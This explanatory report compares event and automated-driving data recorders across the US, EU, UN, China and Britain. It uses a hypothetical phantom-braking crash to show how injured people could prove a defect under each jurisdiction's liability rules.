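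The second recorder is designed to show whether the driver or the automated system was in control. It makes an entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or fails severely. If the driver ends automated driving, the entry shows whether they used the switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. If several events occur within the same second, the recorder must preserve their order. It does not record what the car's sensors detected.

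The regulation leaves national law to determine who may read these entries. OICA's *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) criticized the lack of common rules on access and said that some countries wanted the recorder to store extra data such as location.

China's national standard GB 44497-2024 also requires a log of when the automated system was driving. It has applied since January 2026 to vehicles with automation at Level 3 or above.

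The UN has been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems that do more than lane keeping. Its vehicle forum endorsed guidance on these systems' recorders in June 2025, according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* shows that the European Commission proposed later that year that a dangerously short time to collision should also start a recording, which would capture some near misses.

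None of these recorders is required in cars with nothing more advanced than partial automation, the level at which drivers most easily lose track of what they and the car are each doing.

| Recorder | Which cars | Would it show who or what was in control? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US EDR | Those a carmaker has fitted with one | Only the driver's inputs | The owner or lessee, and others under exceptions |
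| EU EDR | All new cars | Mostly, for five seconds, if something triggers it | National authorities, for accident research |
| UN automated-driving recorder | Those with Level 3 lane keeping | Yes, including how the driver took over | Whoever national law allows |

### What recording costs

Carmakers objected to the longer American recording period mainly because of its cost. The car has to write 20 seconds of data to permanent memory even if the crash cuts its power, so suppliers said it may need a larger reserve of electricity as well as more memory. Fitting these parts could require redesigning the module and crash-testing it again. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that carmakers needed only minor software changes and a little more memory.

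NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 per car for a software update and $2.20 for a full hardware upgrade, or $13 million to $34 million a year for the whole industry. The cost per car is small relative to the price of a new car. The carmakers' argument better supports waiting until a model's next redesign, which is how NHTSA used it. But the agency could not estimate how many lives the extra data would save, so it could not show that the benefits outweighed the cost.

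NHTSA also feared that a tight deadline would lead some carmakers to disable their EDRs. That would have been legal, because Part 563 applies only to cars that have an EDR. It would be illegal in Europe, where cars must have an EDR that cannot be switched off.

When some members of the public raised privacy concerns, NHTSA answered that an event data recorder continually overwrites its data unless there is a crash, does not have to record anything that identifies the driver, and belongs to the car's owner. The automated-driving recorder is more intrusive because it logs the date and time of ordinary trips. UN officials have considered having it store 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. To protect privacy, national law can require a crash report to give only the number of seconds between each entry and the crash.

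### How the European Union shares the burden of proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date that was moved by one day in a May 2026 correction. A car that first went on sale on or before that date stays under the old rules, even if it crashes in 2030.

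A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, including the instructions, so an omission like the one in Ford's manual would be relevant. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules help them.

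| Situation | What the claimant must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds the evidence | Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | The company must disclose relevant evidence |
| The company does not disclose it | The failure to disclose | The court presumes a defect |
| The product broke a safety rule | The rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect |
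| The product obviously malfunctioned | The malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The court presumes a defect |
| The product is defective | The damage is typical of such a defect | The court presumes the causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure | A defect or a causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the link or both |

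The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

### A crash without a log

Suppose Jonas is driving at 90 km/h on a clear country road in 2028, in a car first sold in 2027. The car's AEB brakes hard for no reason. Marta, riding a motorcycle behind him, swerves, falls and breaks her leg without touching the car. No airbag fires and the car's speed changes too slowly to trigger the EDR, so the EDR saves nothing. The car's other modules save nothing either.

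Marta can sue the carmaker even though she never bought anything from it. If a supplier's defective software made the car defective, she can sue the supplier too, and each can be liable for the full amount. She therefore does not have to work out which component failed, as long as she can prove the car was defective.

She first has to make her claim plausible. Her helmet camera shows the car's brake lights and an empty road ahead, and Jonas says his foot was not on the brake. That would probably be enough for a court to order disclosure. There is no log to disclose, but the carmaker should have complaints from other owners, test results and records of how much evidence AEB needs to brake.

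The carmaker may object that these are trade secrets. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets the court keep secrets confidential during the case and afterwards. These limits are a good safeguard against competitors seeing the software, but they may also keep the next family to sue from learning what Marta's lawyers found.

If the carmaker fails to hand over the complaints, the court presumes that the car was defective. A missing log does not trigger this presumption, because the company must disclose only evidence that it has. Marta would also struggle to use the rule on safety requirements. The EDR worked as the law requires, and even a broken EDR might not help her, since recording rules are meant to help explain crashes rather than prevent injuries like her broken leg. She would do better to show that the car broke a rule against needless braking.

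Next, Marta could argue that AEB obviously malfunctioned. The video alone would not prove this, because brake lights come on whether a person or AEB is braking, so the court would also have to believe Jonas, who has a strong reason to blame the car. If the court believed him, it would presume a defect. The carmaker could still argue that every AEB system occasionally raises a false alarm and that people cannot expect perfection, but it would have to persuade the court.

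If the court does not believe Jonas, Marta can turn to the rule on excessive difficulty. Proving a defect would be very difficult because she would have to reconstruct a decision that software made in a fraction of a second and that nobody recorded. She must also show that a defect is likely. It would help if other owners had reported braking at the same spot, or if an expert drove an identical car with the same software there and it also braked.

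An older European judgment would support Marta's use of other owners' reports. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes the 2015 ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. Marta's case would be much weaker if she had only her video and Jonas's account.

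How much the rule helps also depends on a country's usual standard of proof. Having to show only that a defect is "likely" is a real concession where judges normally require something close to certainty, but it may change little in countries like Ireland, where they already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

Once Marta has established a defect, causation should be easier to prove, because a fall by the rider behind is a typical result of sudden braking. The carmaker's best reply would be evidence that Jonas braked, so the missing log now puts the carmaker at a disadvantage rather than Marta. This gives companies some reason to record more, although a company that expects its logs to show faults has a reason to record less.

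The carmaker could not avoid liability by arguing that a later software update introduced the defect, if it controlled the update. Nor could it pay Marta less because Jonas also made a mistake. But her own fault, such as following too closely, can reduce her compensation. If she was riding 20 metres behind the car, she was only 0.8 seconds behind it.

### The same crash in the United States

American plaintiffs already have strong powers to demand documents and question a company's engineers before trial. But Marta would have to prove the defect and the causal link herself. In many states, a jury may infer a defect if a product fails in a way that normally happens only when something is wrong with it, provided the plaintiff rules out other causes. Marta would have to rule out Jonas's use of the pedals. Even then, the jury could reject the inference, whereas a European court must presume a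 defect once the conditions are met. The Standing General Order database would not help her because it does not cover crashes involving only AEB.

The two systems also treat missing evidence differently. In the Benavides case, the judge refused the harshest penalties because the plaintiffs had not proved that Tesla withheld the data on purpose. The European presumption depends on the failure to disclose, and the directive does not mention intent. On the same facts, a European court could have presumed a defect even if Tesla had made an honest mistake, although the plaintiffs would still have needed someone to discover that the data existed.

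Because the driver was also at fault in the Benavides case, Tesla owed only 33% of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, a carmaker whose defect helped cause such a crash would owe the victims full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. However, European awards are usually much smaller, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

### Britain's answerable company

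Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it may drive itself on British roads, and a company called the *authorised self-driving entity* must take responsibility for how it drives. Regulators can fine that company or order it to fix a problem. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that result from how it drives. They must still take over when the car signals them to and gives them enough time.

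The Act also makes it an offence, in some circumstances, for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, and lets the government require companies to collect and share data. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

This works together with the insurance law of 2018, under which the insurer pays an injured person first. If Jonas's car had been driving itself with authorisation, Marta would need to show that it was doing so and that it caused her fall, but not why it braked. A log that reliably recorded only the time self-driving began could be enough.

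Neither law would help Marta in the crash as it happened, because Jonas was driving and AEB only intervened. The Act also excludes partial automation, since a car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to watch the road. She would have to show that Jonas drove carelessly, or sue the carmaker under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 and prove the defect without the new European presumptions.
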